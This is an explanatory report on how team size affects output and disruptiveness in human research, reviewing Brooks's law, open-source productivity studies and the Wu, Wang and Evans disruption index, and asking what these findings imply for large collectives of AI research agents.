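# Team size, coordination costs and disruptiveness in human research, and what they imply for collectives of AI researchers

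## The question and the terms it needs

An AI researcher collective is a large number of AI agents, often copies of one model, that work on research at the same time. An agent is a language model that can act through software. It writes and runs code, reads the results and chooses its next step. A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, but each has its own working context (the instructions, files and notes it uses). Starting another copy takes little besides computing power, so a laboratory whose model can do research can add researchers faster than any human institution.

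Small collectives of AI agents are already common. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, and a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. Future collectives could be far larger. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's hardware can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that a model uses to do a researcher's day of work. This gives about 20 million AI researchers, with allowance for a tenfold error in either direction. They assume AI of expert ability at today's running costs. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated about 7 million, with a 90% interval from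 400,000 to around 300 million, and covered only tasks that AI could already do. By comparison, human researchers at the leading companies number in the thousands.

If a laboratory can run a hundred copies of an AI researcher, or a million, how much faster does research go, and does the nature of the research change? Guesses at the speedup are much smaller than the increase in headcount. The thought experiment *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* describes a company with 200,000 AI researchers, fifty times the workforce of an ordinary AI company, each working fifty times faster than a human. This gives the company 2,500 times as much researcher time, but the author's best guess is that progress would be about 20 times faster.

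People who expect little from sheer numbers often cite two findings about human groups. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks stated Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) reports that small teams tend to produce work that displaces its predecessors, while large teams tend to produce work that builds on them. People who cite these findings infer that groups of AI researchers, like human groups, will lose output and originality as they grow.

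### Total output, output per member and character

"Losing output" can mean that the whole group produces less in a given time, or that each member does. Whether the output disrupts earlier work or develops it is a separate question. An invented laboratory shows how far these three things can diverge. Its agents produce usable results, a few of which open a new line of research.

| Agents | Results per agent per week | Total results per week | Results that open a new line |
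|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 4 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 2 |

As the laboratory grows from 1 agent to 100, average output per agent falls by four fifths while total output rises twentyfold. Psychologists call the falling average the Ringelmann effect, and a total that grows more slowly than the headcount is a diseconomy of scale. Neither is a reason to stop adding agents if agents are cheap. Only the step from 100 to 200 agents resembles Brooks's law, because total output falls only in that step.

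The last column can also mislead. With 100 agents, one result in fifty opens a new line, compared with one in ten for a single agent, so the typical result is less original. But the laboratory still opens four new lines a week instead of one.

The fall in average output per member is a more pressing problem for human teams than for teams of AI copies, because an institution pays each person a salary however little the last one adds. Copies use chips that could be doing other work, above all running experiments. Adding copies may remain the better use of those chips long after the average has dropped, but it may stop being so early on if the laboratory is short of experiments.

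### Teams, fields and pools

A laboratory with a hundred agents must also decide how to arrange them. It can put them all in one team, which works on a single product such as a program or a paper. The parts of that product have to fit together, so the members have to keep one another informed.

It can instead set up something like a scientific field, in which many teams pursue their own projects and read one another's results. Most members never need to speak to each other. The typical loss is redundancy, where two teams find the same thing and the second finding is worth almost nothing. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second copy of an idea adds nothing to the first, whereas a second factory doubles the supply of goods.

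Or it can run a pool, a set of independent attempts at one problem from which it keeps the best. The members of a pool repeat each other's work by design and need not communicate. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But attempts by copies of one model are not fully independent. In the extreme case, every copy has the same blind spots, so all the attempts succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 1%. A pool also needs a way to recognize its best attempt, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and hard for a proposed research direction.

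The human evidence covers some of these cases better than others. Brooks's law is about adding people to a single project partway through, with the team's total output measured by when the project is finished. Studies of software repositories also look at teams on one project, but they mostly measure output per member. In the largest such study cited here, *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), which covers 58 open-source projects and more than 30,000 developers, productivity per developer fell as teams grew. The teams' total output could still have risen.

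The disruption finding relates the size of the team behind a single paper, patent or program to how disruptive that work is. Wu and colleagues scored each work by whether later works cite it alone or together with its sources. They did not measure how many works a team of a given size produces in a year, so their result cannot show that large teams slow research down. It also does not show that a field with more researchers produces fewer disruptive works.

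Neither of the two famous findings bears directly on pools. The evidence on whole fields instead compares the number of researchers with the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues cite such work on computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has required more and more research labor. But that pattern combines the effects of redundancy among many researchers working at once and the growing difficulty of the problems that remain.

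If a laboratory learned that teams of a hundred agents work badly, it could divide a million copies into 200,000 teams of five. Findings about teams therefore matter more for how a laboratory should group its copies than for how many it can use. A limit on the number would have to come from something else, such as a shortage of distinct and useful projects for 200,000 teams.

### Work that cannot be divided

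Some tasks take the same time however many workers are available, because each step needs the result of the step before. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. Much of debugging is like this, since a programmer often cannot see the next fault until the previous one is fixed. In AI research the clearest case is the training run, which according to Chan and colleagues can now take three months or more. A laboratory with enough chips can start several runs at once, but adding researchers does not make any of them finish sooner, and a researcher who needs the trained model to choose the next experiment has to wait.

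Coordination cost is the time and effort that members spend dividing the work, informing one another, waiting for one another and combining their results. It arises even in tasks that a group can divide well. It grows with the group, and can grow faster than the group does. If every member has to coordinate with every other, *n* members form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten members form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

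A formula from computer engineering puts the two limits side by side. Holtman and Gunther (2008), in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability*, describe how much work a system gets through when *N* processors or users share it, compared with one:

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

Here α is the share of the work that must be done one piece at a time, and β is the extra work needed to keep each pair of workers consistent with one another. If α = 0.05 and β = 0, a hundred workers produce 16.8 times as much as one, and a million produce just under 20 times as much. Under Amdahl's law, no number of workers can exceed 1/α, or 20 times the output of one. If β is just 0.0001, a hundred workers produce 14.4 times as much as one, which is about the most that any number can produce. A thousand produce 6.6 times as much, and ten thousand produce less than a single worker.

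Indivisible steps make the curve level off, and pairwise coordination makes it eventually fall. Holtman and Gunther built the formula for computers and fitted it to measurements of software under load. They note that it resembles Brooks's law if *N* counts people, but this is an analogy, and the values of α and β above are invented. Real groups also avoid much of this pairwise coordination by having members report to a coordinator or read a shared record.

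The remedies also differ. Better shared notes or a clearer division of labor would lower β without shortening the indivisible steps. Shortening or eliminating those steps requires faster chips, smaller experiments or a method that doesn't need them. Copies that think fifty times faster than people would shorten the steps that consist of thinking, so experiments would take up a larger share of the total time.

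Amdahl's ceiling applies to a job of fixed size. If the job grows with the number of workers, most of the ceiling disappears. Under Gustafson's law, a variant that assumes such growth, the same α of 0.05 lets a hundred workers do about 95 times as much as one. A laboratory that uses extra copies to open more projects, rather than to speed up one, is in roughly this position. Each project still takes as long as before, so opening more of them doesn't shorten a sequence of discoveries in which each depends on the last.

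### What the inference requires

We can extend a finding from human teams to AI copies only if it is true of people, for the outcome and kind of group in question, and whatever causes it in people is also present among copies.

The human findings can't be taken for granted, because studies of software teams disagree about how output changes with team size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reviews studies that found diseconomies of scale, as well as a study of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which output grew faster than the team. Even a well-established correlation between team size and output would not show that size was the cause, because large teams may take on different work from the start.

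Brooks blamed the delay on training newcomers and on communication among team members. The training burden looks much lighter for copies of an AI. A new copy starts with the same weights as the others, and Trammell notes that it can also start with the same context, without years of education. The communication burden is harder to remove, since two agents editing the same program still have to learn of each other's changes. The causes of the disruption finding are less certain, even for people. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams need steady funding and success, which gives them more to lose from failure. A copy has no career to protect, although the laboratory that pays for its computing may well prefer dependable results.

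*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which shares an author with that study, discusses AI collectives directly and draws a more hopeful lesson from the human research. It describes agents that start new copies of themselves, give them subtasks and recombine the results. It argues that a century of work on team size, hierarchy and the division of labor should guide the design of such groups, and that almost none of it has reached research on AI reasoning. On this view, the human findings are more a list of faults to design around than a forecast. The essay does not measure how much a well-designed collective gains from additional members.

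Even if the causes found in human teams turned out to be absent, AI collectives could still lose something as they grow. Trammell observes that the biases of today's models are highly correlated across instances, so a large group of copies may explore less than a smaller group of people with different training and habits of mind.

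## Brooks's law and the software projects that test it

Brooks drew his law from his experience managing OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, a job he took on in 1964. At its peak more than a thousand people worked on it, including clerks, writers and machine operators as well as programmers, and he estimates that it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. In the preface to *The Mythical Man-Month* he concedes that the system was late, needed more memory than planned, cost several times the estimate and performed poorly until several releases after the first. He had found managing the development of the System/360 hardware very different, and he wrote the book to explain why programming was so hard to manage.

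The title refers to the man-month, the unit in which managers estimated software projects. A job of 12 man-months costs the same whether three people spend four months on it or twelve people spend one. Brooks argued that the two teams would not necessarily get the same amount done, because people and months are interchangeable only if workers can divide a task and do it without talking to each other, as they can when they reap wheat or pick cotton.

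### Three costs of adding people

Some of the work in a software project, especially debugging, cannot be divided. Brooks's rule of thumb was to allot a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to writing code and half to testing. Writing code is the part that extra programmers can most easily share, so adding any number of them would leave most of the schedule unchanged.

Newcomers also need training in the technology, the project's goals, its overall strategy and the plan of work. Each newcomer has to learn all of this, so the training burden grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Training them also takes experienced members away from work on the program.

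The time spent on communication grows faster than the time spent on training if everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, because the number of pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, rises faster than the number of people. Meetings of three or more people add to that time. Brooks thought that in software the effort of communicating soon outweighs whatever a team gains by dividing the work.

To see how that can happen, suppose that coordinating with each teammate takes 1% of a person's working time. In a team of *n*, everyone then loses 0.01(*n* − 1) of their time. If we count one undistracted person's work as 1, the team's net output is *n*(1 − 0.01(*n* − 1)). The table compares this with the output of a team in which each member coordinates with only eight others.

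| Team size | Net output if everyone deals with everyone | Net output if each member deals with eight others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 46 |
| 100 | 1 | 92 |

When everyone deals with everyone, output peaks at about fifty members, who produce as much as 25.5 people would if they had no coordinating to do. A hundred people would spend nearly all their time keeping one another informed, but they lose only 8% of it if each has eight contacts. Dealing with a colleague takes the same time in both cases, so the difference comes from how many colleagues each person has to deal with. That number depends on how well the product divides into parts that different people can build separately.

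### Why the law concerns late projects

Brooks supports the law with an example. Three programmers have four months for a job estimated at 12 man-months, with a milestone due at the end of each month. They reach the first milestone only after two months. If the estimate was wrong for the first part alone, 9 man-months of work remain. Finishing in the remaining two months would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the original programmers spends the third month training them, and only the other two make progress. At the end of that month, five trained people have one month to do at least 7 man-months of work. The team also has to split the job five ways instead of three, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing.

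Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined. His figures don't quite show this. Without the newcomers, three people would need three more months for the remaining 9 man-months, and the job would take five months in all. With them, if training were the only extra work, five people would finish the last 7 man-months in 1.4 months, and the job would take 4.4 months. To cancel that gain, dividing the work again and testing it for longer would have to take another 3 man-months. Brooks thought this extra work would be substantial but didn't estimate it, and he acknowledged that he was "oversimplifying outrageously" in stating the law.

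The example does show why lateness matters. A team loses time to training and reorganization when the newcomers arrive, and it benefits from their work only in the following months. Near the deadline, too few months may remain to make up the lost time. The same two people, added at the start of a long project, could make it up many times over. Brooks also warned that a manager who sees no improvement after a month will be tempted to add still more people, which starts the cycle again.

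The law is therefore much narrower than the claim that large teams are slow. Brooks thought that small teams were too slow for the largest systems. He imagined ten excellent programmers building OS/360, and assumed that they were seven times as productive as mediocre ones and that the reduced communication in a small team gave another factor of seven. They would still need about ten years (5,000 person-years / (10 × 7 × 7)), by which time the product might be obsolete.

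### The surgical team

Brooks wanted a way to put many people to work on a system that only a few had designed. He took up Harlan Mills's proposal to divide a large job into segments and give each segment to a team organized like a surgical team. One person, the "surgeon", specifies, designs, codes and tests the program and drafts its documentation. A less experienced copilot knows all the code, discusses the design and often represents the team in talks with other teams. The other eight members support them: an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a records clerk, a toolsmith, a tester and an expert on the programming language.

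Two programmers who split a job equally have to negotiate how their halves fit together, but the surgeon and copilot do not, because the surgeon decides. The arrangement also reduces communication between teams. Two hundred people form 19,900 pairs, but if they work in twenty surgical teams and one person speaks for each, only 190 pairs have to agree on how the segments fit together.

Brooks also wanted a few people to do the design because programmers differ widely in ability. He cites a study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant in which the best of a group of experienced programmers were about ten times as productive as the worst. He concluded that if a 200-person project has 25 managers who are its best programmers, the company should dismiss the other 175 people and put the managers back to programming. This argument is weaker for copies of a single model, which would not differ in ability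 as much, but having fewer designers would still reduce communication. Researchers have since tried Brooks's surgical team with AI agents.

### Measuring output in open-source projects

Brooks based his argument on experience and made-up numbers. Most of the later statistical evidence cited here comes from open-source software, whose development leaves a detailed public record. On the hosting site GitHub, programmers submit changes in batches called commits, and the record shows who made each commit, when, and which lines changed. Researchers can therefore count the people and the output in each week of a project's history.

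Studies of software projects usually fit a curve in which total output is proportional to *n*^β, where *n* is the number of developers. If β is above 1, output grows faster than the team. If β is between 0 and 1, output grows more slowly than the team, which corresponds to the Ringelmann effect. Total output falls as the team grows, as Brooks's law describes, only if β is below 0. Some studies instead report the exponent for output per developer, which is β − 1.

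In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (2014), Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi applied this method to 164 projects, comparing the number of commits in each five-day period with the number of developers active in it. The average β was about 4/3, which means doubling the active developers multiplied output by about 2.5. For the Apache web server, β was about 1.5. In 104 of the 164 projects, output on average grew faster than the number of developers.

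Sornette and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that commits set off further commits, as when a developer notices another's change and fixes a bug in it. The other is that a few programmers contribute far more than the rest, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If contributions are unequal enough, average output rises with group size even if no one works faster in a larger group. The researchers did not determine which explanation was right. They found the effect mostly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers, and they acknowledge that their sample favored successful projects.

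Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015) came to the opposite conclusion in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, the study of 58 projects and more than 30,000 developers mentioned earlier. They objected to counting commits because a commit can change one character or thousands of lines. Developers in large teams also tend to submit their work in smaller pieces to avoid conflicts with one another, so the same work produces more commits. They instead measured output by how many characters a programmer would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old version of the code into the new one.

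Scholtes and colleagues chose their projects from the 100 that other programmers had copied most often on GitHub, and required each to have had at least 50 developers over its history. In the main regression, output grew more slowly than the team in all 58 projects. Output per developer active in a given week fell as the team grew, with a slope of −0.24 for commits and −0.36 for edited characters. When they divided output by the whole team instead, the slopes were −0.75 and −0.86.

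The steeper slopes, which are for the whole team, reflect both how well a project keeps its contributors and how much those contributors produce. Open-source projects have no membership lists, so the study counted as a member anyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days, and many of these people had done nothing for months. The slopes for active developers are closer to what a manager would want to know, but team size accounted for only 8% of the variation in edited characters per active developer.

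### Why the two studies disagreed

In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2019), Maillart and Sornette replied that the studies had looked at different projects and different quantities. They argued that an average is a poor summary when a few people do most of the work, and said that they were interested in bursts of activity. They also noted that Scholtes and colleagues had studied only large projects. In Maillart and Sornette's own data, β was around 1 or lower once more than 30 to 50 developers were active. They thereby concede much of the argument about large teams, since a β of 1 means that a larger team has no advantage per person.

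In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Christian Gut and Alfredo Goldman tested whether the choice of projects explained the disagreement by applying both methods to the same projects. The original samples were very different, as 134 of the 164 projects in the Sornette sample had fewer than 50 contributors, but the result depended more on the method than on the projects. Output grew faster than the team in 55 of the 58 large projects when they used Sornette's method, and more slowly than the team in 130 of 159 projects from the Sornette sample when they used Scholtes's.

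Part of the reason was an unreported filter. Sornette and colleagues had divided each project's history into 250-day periods, estimated β for each period and averaged the results. Gut and Goldman could reproduce these averages only by leaving out every period in which β was not significantly different from zero at the 1% level. β is close to zero when output barely rises with the number of developers, so the filter tended to remove the periods in which larger teams did worst. Without the filter, the average β fell by about 15%, and output grew more slowly than the team in 30 of the 206 projects across both samples, up from 4 with the filter.

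Scholtes's method had a bias in the other direction. Programmers sometimes write a large amount of code privately and upload it when they open a project on GitHub. The upload makes the tiny starting team look enormously productive and the larger teams that come later look unproductive by comparison. When Gut and Goldman left out the first 330 days of each project, the number of projects whose output grew faster than their team rose from 29 to 76, out of a little over 200.

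These corrections narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. Sornette's method still shows output growing faster than the team in about 85% of projects, and Scholtes's method in about 37%. Some of the remaining gap may come from how each study counts a team. Sornette's five-day periods compare a project's busy weeks with its quiet ones. An approaching release can bring in more developers and make each of them work harder, which raises β even if they gain nothing from working together. Scholtes's 295-day window has the opposite problem, because people who have left still count as members.

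### A sample across team sizes

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, tried to avoid the sampling problem from the start. Among the active collaborative projects they found on GitHub, nearly 96,000 had two to four members and only 28 had more than 871, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of small teams. They therefore sorted projects into ten bands by size and drew a similar number from most of them. The final sample had 201 projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 members. All three researchers behind the study of 58 projects also worked on this one, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work.

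They measured output in eight ways, including commits, edited characters, lines of code and the complexity of the program. Output per developer fell with team size on all eight measures, with slopes between −0.20 and −0.34. The table shows what the main estimates imply if a team doubles in size.

| Study | Output measure | Change in output per developer | Change in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
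| Sornette and colleagues | commits | +26% | +152% |
| Scholtes and colleagues, whole team | commits | −41% | +19% |
| Scholtes and colleagues, whole team | edited characters | −45% | +10% |
| Gote and colleagues | eight measures | −13% to −21% | +58% to +74% |

Even on the most pessimistic estimate, the larger team produces more in total. These averages over many projects support a diseconomy of scale, but not the stronger claim that adding people reduces output. The estimates from Gote and colleagues are the best guide because their sample covers the whole range of team sizes, though they may still somewhat overstate how quickly output per person falls as teams grow. The researchers discarded the largest and smallest 2.5% of commits to remove uploads of old code, but Gut and Goldman found that the same precaution did not fully remove the problem from Scholtes's method, perhaps because programmers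 often upload old code in small pieces.

Small teams may be an exception. Gut and Goldman summarize the 201-project study as showing slight economies of scale below 20 developers and diseconomies above. The evidence for the economies is thin. When Gote and colleagues allowed the relationship between team size and output per developer to curve, output per developer peaked at a team of 7 on one measure and 19 on another. On the other six measures, they found no significant rise among small teams. Both peaks disappeared when they accounted for how developers worked together. These results are a weak basis for choosing 7 or 19 as the right team size.

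Team size alone explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in output per developer, depending on the measure. This rose to between 33% and 49% when the model also included how many other people's code the average developer edited and what share of edits were to code that someone else had written. With both held constant, the slope for team size steepened to between −0.36 and −0.52. This does not mean that growth does more harm than the simpler estimates suggest, because developers in larger teams edit the code of more people, and a comparison that holds this number constant describes an unusual kind of growth. The simpler slopes are more relevant to a laboratory that wants to know what usually happens when a team expands.

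### Editing other people's code

In the models of Gote and colleagues, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of edits made to other people's code was associated with roughly 10% to 28% less output per developer. This could help explain why large teams do worse, since a developer with many colleagues is more likely to be editing code that one of them wrote.

An earlier study of six projects, *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net*, examined the effect one contribution at a time. It compared how many characters per hour developers changed in their own code and in other people's. The hours are a rough estimate, because the study had to count all the time since the developer's previous commit, including meals and sleep. After adjusting for the complexity of the code, the developer's experience in the project and other differences, it found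 that developers were between 14% and 128% more productive on their own code. For the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the difference was about 26%.

The researchers interpret this as a cost of coordination, and some of it may be. But a programmer also has to understand unfamiliar code before changing it, which takes time even if there is nobody to consult. In that case, the cost is more like that of training than of communication. Clearer code and better documentation would reduce it without changing the team's size.

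How often people edit each other's code depends heavily on the product. Scholtes and colleagues compared the two extremes among the large projects that their model fitted best. Specs is a catalog of more than 7,000 software libraries, each with its own small group of maintainers who have little reason to edit other entries. Its output per member fell only slightly as the project grew, with a slope of −0.12, so doubling the team raised total output by 84%. Zend Framework 2 is a set of tools for building websites, and its parts have to work together. Its slope was −1.9, which implies that total output fell by nearly half when the team doubled.

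Zend therefore fits the pattern Brooks feared, where more people produce less in total. As its team grew, each developer edited code by more colleagues. In Specs, that number grew about a quarter as fast. Across 48 projects, Scholtes and colleagues found that output per member tended to fall faster where this network of shared editing grew denser, though the relationship was loose. Zend also had strict rules for contributors and required tests for every piece of code. Some of the apparent loss may therefore reflect effort that made the software better, which a count of edited characters does not measure.

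How a team divides its work is also related to its productivity. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* describes a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors. The study calculated each team's "effective team size" from how evenly its members shared the work. Ten people who contribute equally have an effective size of 10. If one person does 91% of the work and nine others do 1% each, the effective size is about 1.6. Teams with a smaller effective size were more productive. This pattern resembles Brooks's surgical team, with a few people doing most of the programming and others contributing occasionally. It may also arise simply because one exceptionally productive member gives a team both high output and an uneven division of work.

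### Industrial projects

Companies assign people to projects and set deadlines, so their records are in some ways closer to the situation Brooks described. These records are also harder to obtain and less detailed, and studies of them have mixed results. In their review, Scholtes and colleagues cite a study of 99 European Space Agency projects in which productivity fell significantly as teams grew. They also cite Comstock and colleagues, who studied more than 4,000 industrial projects and concluded that doubling a team does not halve the time it needs. That is a diseconomy of scale, but the larger team could still finish sooner.

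Other studies found no such pattern. Premraj and colleagues examined more than 600 projects from Finnish companies and found no significant relationship between productivity and program size. Lavazza and colleagues used an international collection of industrial data so uneven in quality that they discarded more than half of it. According to Gut and Goldman, Lavazza's team could establish neither economies nor diseconomies of scale in most cases. The team found economies in projects written in Java and Visual Basic and in some projects that improved existing software, and diseconomies only in projects written in PL/I, an older language. Studies of software maintenance have also found economies, perhaps because a team can save time by handling many change requests together.

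Cost-estimation models nevertheless assume a diseconomy of scale. The best known is COCOMO II, which the software engineer Barry Boehm and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It estimates the labor a project needs by raising the program's size to a power that depends on the character of the project, then adjusting the result for other conditions. An exponent above 1 means that a program twice as large needs more than twice the labor. With an exponent of 1.1, for example, it needs 2.14 times as much.

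The COCOMO II exponent describes how labor rises with the size of the product, whereas the slopes from the GitHub studies describe how output changes with the number of people. A larger program usually needs a larger team, but it also has more parts that can interfere with one another, which would make the work harder even for a single programmer. An exponent above 1 is therefore consistent with Brooks's argument about communication, but it doesn't show how much of the extra labor comes from communication.

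### What commits and edits can show

All the measures from GitHub count activity. A programmer who replaces a thousand clumsy lines with fifty good ones may have done more for a project than one who adds another thousand. Gote and colleagues partly allow for this by counting a reduction in complexity as output, but they still measure the size of a change rather than its value. Their eight measures mostly agree, so the result is unlikely to depend on the choice between, say, lines and characters, but this agreement does not show that any of them measures how useful the software is. If large teams spend more time on reviews and tests, they will appear less productive on all eight.

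The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because volunteers choose which projects to join and often choose ones that are already growing. A project's popularity can make large teams look productive by attracting new members and encouraging existing ones to work more, or unproductive by attracting people who fix one small thing and never return. Scholtes and colleagues repeated their analysis without one-time contributors and still found that output per developer fell as teams grew, so these contributors are not the whole explanation. But a young project with five developers may differ in other ways from the same project a decade later with five hundred. Much of the basic code already exists by then, and the remaining work may consist of small, careful changes.

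A direct test of Brooks's law would add people to some late projects but not others and compare when they finish. None of the studies described here did that. Open-source projects often have no fixed deadline, and a volunteer who joins one does not necessarily take an experienced member away from other work for a month. The repositories provide fairly good evidence that average output per developer falls as software teams grow, at least beyond a few dozen people, and that it falls faster when people have to work on the same code. The claim that adding people to a late project delays it further still rests mainly on Brooks's experience and his reasoning about training and reorganization.

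## The finding that small teams disrupt and large teams develop

Wu and colleagues studied the kind of work a team produces, whereas Brooks and the researchers who examined software repositories studied the amount. Earlier research had found that papers and patents by large teams receive slightly more citations, but a citation count doesn't show whether a work opened a new direction or improved on an existing one. Wu and colleagues distinguished the two by looking at what later authors cited alongside each work.

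They collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, of which about 27 million entered the main analysis.

| Works | Collected | Analyzed | What counts as a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles, 1954–2014 | 42 million | 24 million | A reference in a later article |
| US patents | 4.9 million (1976–2014) | 2.5 million (2002–2014) | A reference that a later applicant supplied |
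| GitHub projects, 2011–2014 | 16 million | 26,900 | A main contributor to another project copying the code |

The article sample shrank mainly because a third of the articles had no citations. The software sample shrank far more, to fewer than two projects in a thousand. A copy counted as a citation only if the person who made it was working on another project at the time and contributed more to that project than its average member.

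### The disruption index

Wu and colleagues used a score that Funk and Owen-Smith had devised for patents, the disruption index. It sorts later works into three groups. Some cite the work but none of its references (*n*ᵢ), some cite the work together with at least one of its references (*n*ⱼ), and some cite at least one of the references but not the work itself (*n*ₖ). The index is

D = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

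Suppose 60 later papers cite only the work, 20 cite both the work and its references, and 120 cite only the references. Then D = (60 − 20) / 200 = 0.2. The score is 1 if every later paper cites only the work, and −1 if every later paper cites both. The table gives this example and three variations, all with 80 citations to the work.

| Example | Cite only the work | Cite both | Cite only the references | D |
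|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 20 | 120 | 0.2 |
| Less popular references | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Famous references | 60 | 20 | 9,920 | 0.004 |
| Usually cited with its references | 20 | 60 | 120 | −0.2 |

A score near zero can therefore mean either that later authors are evenly divided between citing the work alone and citing it with its references, or that the references are so widely cited that the work's own citations hardly affect the result. Most works score close to zero, usually slightly below it. Wu and colleagues compared the titles of about 6.4 million disruptive papers, which scored above zero, with those of 16.3 million developing papers, which scored below it.

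They illustrate the extremes with two physics papers that have similar numbers of citations. The first, published in 1987 by Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, introduced self-organized criticality, the idea that some systems drift by themselves toward a state in which a small disturbance can set off a change of any size. Most papers that cite it don't cite its references, so it scores 0.86, in the top 1%. The second, published in 1995, reports turning sodium into a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which very cold atoms behave as one. Later authors nearly always cite it with older work, including the 1920s papers in which Bose and Einstein laid out the theory, so it scores −0.58, in the bottom 3%.

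The sodium paper contributed to Wolfgang Ketterle's Nobel Prize in 2001, so a developing paper can be a major achievement. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) attribute its low score to the fact that it extended a recent result. Another group had made a condensate from rubidium atoms shortly before, and the sodium experiment produced a condensate more than a hundred times larger. Using a different database, Lin, Yang and Wu calculated a similar score of −0.55 for the sodium paper.

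Wu and colleagues also checked the index against scientists' judgment. They asked 20 researchers from various fields to name papers that had disrupted or developed their subject, and received 190 answers. The papers named as disruptive had an average score of 0.215, in the top 2%, while those named as developing averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13%. If we pick one paper at random from each group, the index ranks the disruptive one higher about 83% of the time. This is encouraging, but the panel was small, and Wu and colleagues had shown its members the two physics papers as examples.

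A larger check used the titles of papers. Words such as "introduce" and "change" were more common in the titles of disruptive papers, and words such as "confirm" and "endorse" were more common in those of developing papers. The titles of developing papers were also much more likely to name an earlier scientist whose work the paper cited. The index therefore seems to capture something about how scientists present their work, as well as how others later cite it.

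### How scores change with team size

Average disruption fell steadily as teams grew, for papers, patents and software. Wu and colleagues report the decline in percentiles, where a work's percentile is the share of works with a lower score. Between teams of 1 and teams of 50, the average fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software.

These falls look large partly because many scores are close to zero. Review articles, for example, had an average score of −0.0009, at the 46th percentile, while the original papers they reviewed had an average of 0.0008, at the 77th. A difference of less than 0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1, covers 31 percentile points. An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), estimated that each additional author lowered a paper's score by about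 0.00027. At that rate, a ten-author paper would score about 0.0024 lower than a solo paper. It is hard to say what such a small difference means for a typical paper.

Highly disruptive papers are a better guide because their scores are far from those of most papers. Of single-author papers, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. Both figures would be 5% if team size made no difference. A solo paper was about six times as likely as a ten-author paper to be highly disruptive.

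Ten-author papers were 50% more likely to be among the most-cited 5% than papers by one author or by five, which were equally likely to be. The difference in disruption was greatest among highly cited papers, where small teams' work was especially disruptive and large teams' work was especially likely to develop existing ideas. A laboratory that judged its groups by citations alone would therefore tend to favor large ones, and might not notice that it was producing fewer new directions.

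The basic pattern for papers is easy to reproduce. *SciSciNet*, which introduces a public database for research on science, reports it in 48.6 million publications. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, also found it in 47 million, but they attribute most of it to the longer reference lists of large teams. Lin and colleagues reject that explanation.

The patent result depends on whose citations are counted. Applicants cite earlier patents, and the patent office's examiners add others. Wu and colleagues used only the applicants' citations, arguing that these show what an invention built on, whereas examiners' citations show what it competes with. In the 2017 version, they tried both for patents from 2009, and disruption fell with team size using applicants' citations but rose using examiners'. Their reason for preferring applicants' citations is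 sensible, but the conflicting results make the patent evidence less secure than the evidence from papers.

The software result has a different weakness. In 69% of the projects analyzed, the disruption score was exactly 1, the maximum. Any project that copied nothing and was later copied gets this score, because it has no sources that later projects could also copy. The index therefore cannot distinguish a major innovation from a handy tool for most of the projects analyzed.

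### The same scientists in teams of different sizes

Wu and colleagues found that disruption falls as teams grow even among papers by the same author. They made this comparison because large teams might produce less disruptive work simply because different people join them. Their regression gave each of 38 million scientists a separate baseline and adjusted for publication year and field. If a scientist's solo papers are more disruptive than the papers they write with nine others, differences in talent or temperament between scientists cannot be the reason.

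In the 2017 version, Wu and colleagues used the publication records of 88,863 scientists with Google Scholar profiles to measure how much of the decline remained when they compared each scientist's papers only with one another. Each additional author lowered the score by 0.00027 when they compared papers across all the scientists, and by 0.00018, or two-thirds as much, when they compared papers by the same scientist. Adding a hundred variables that described the content of each paper's title and abstract barely changed the second figure, which became 0.00017.

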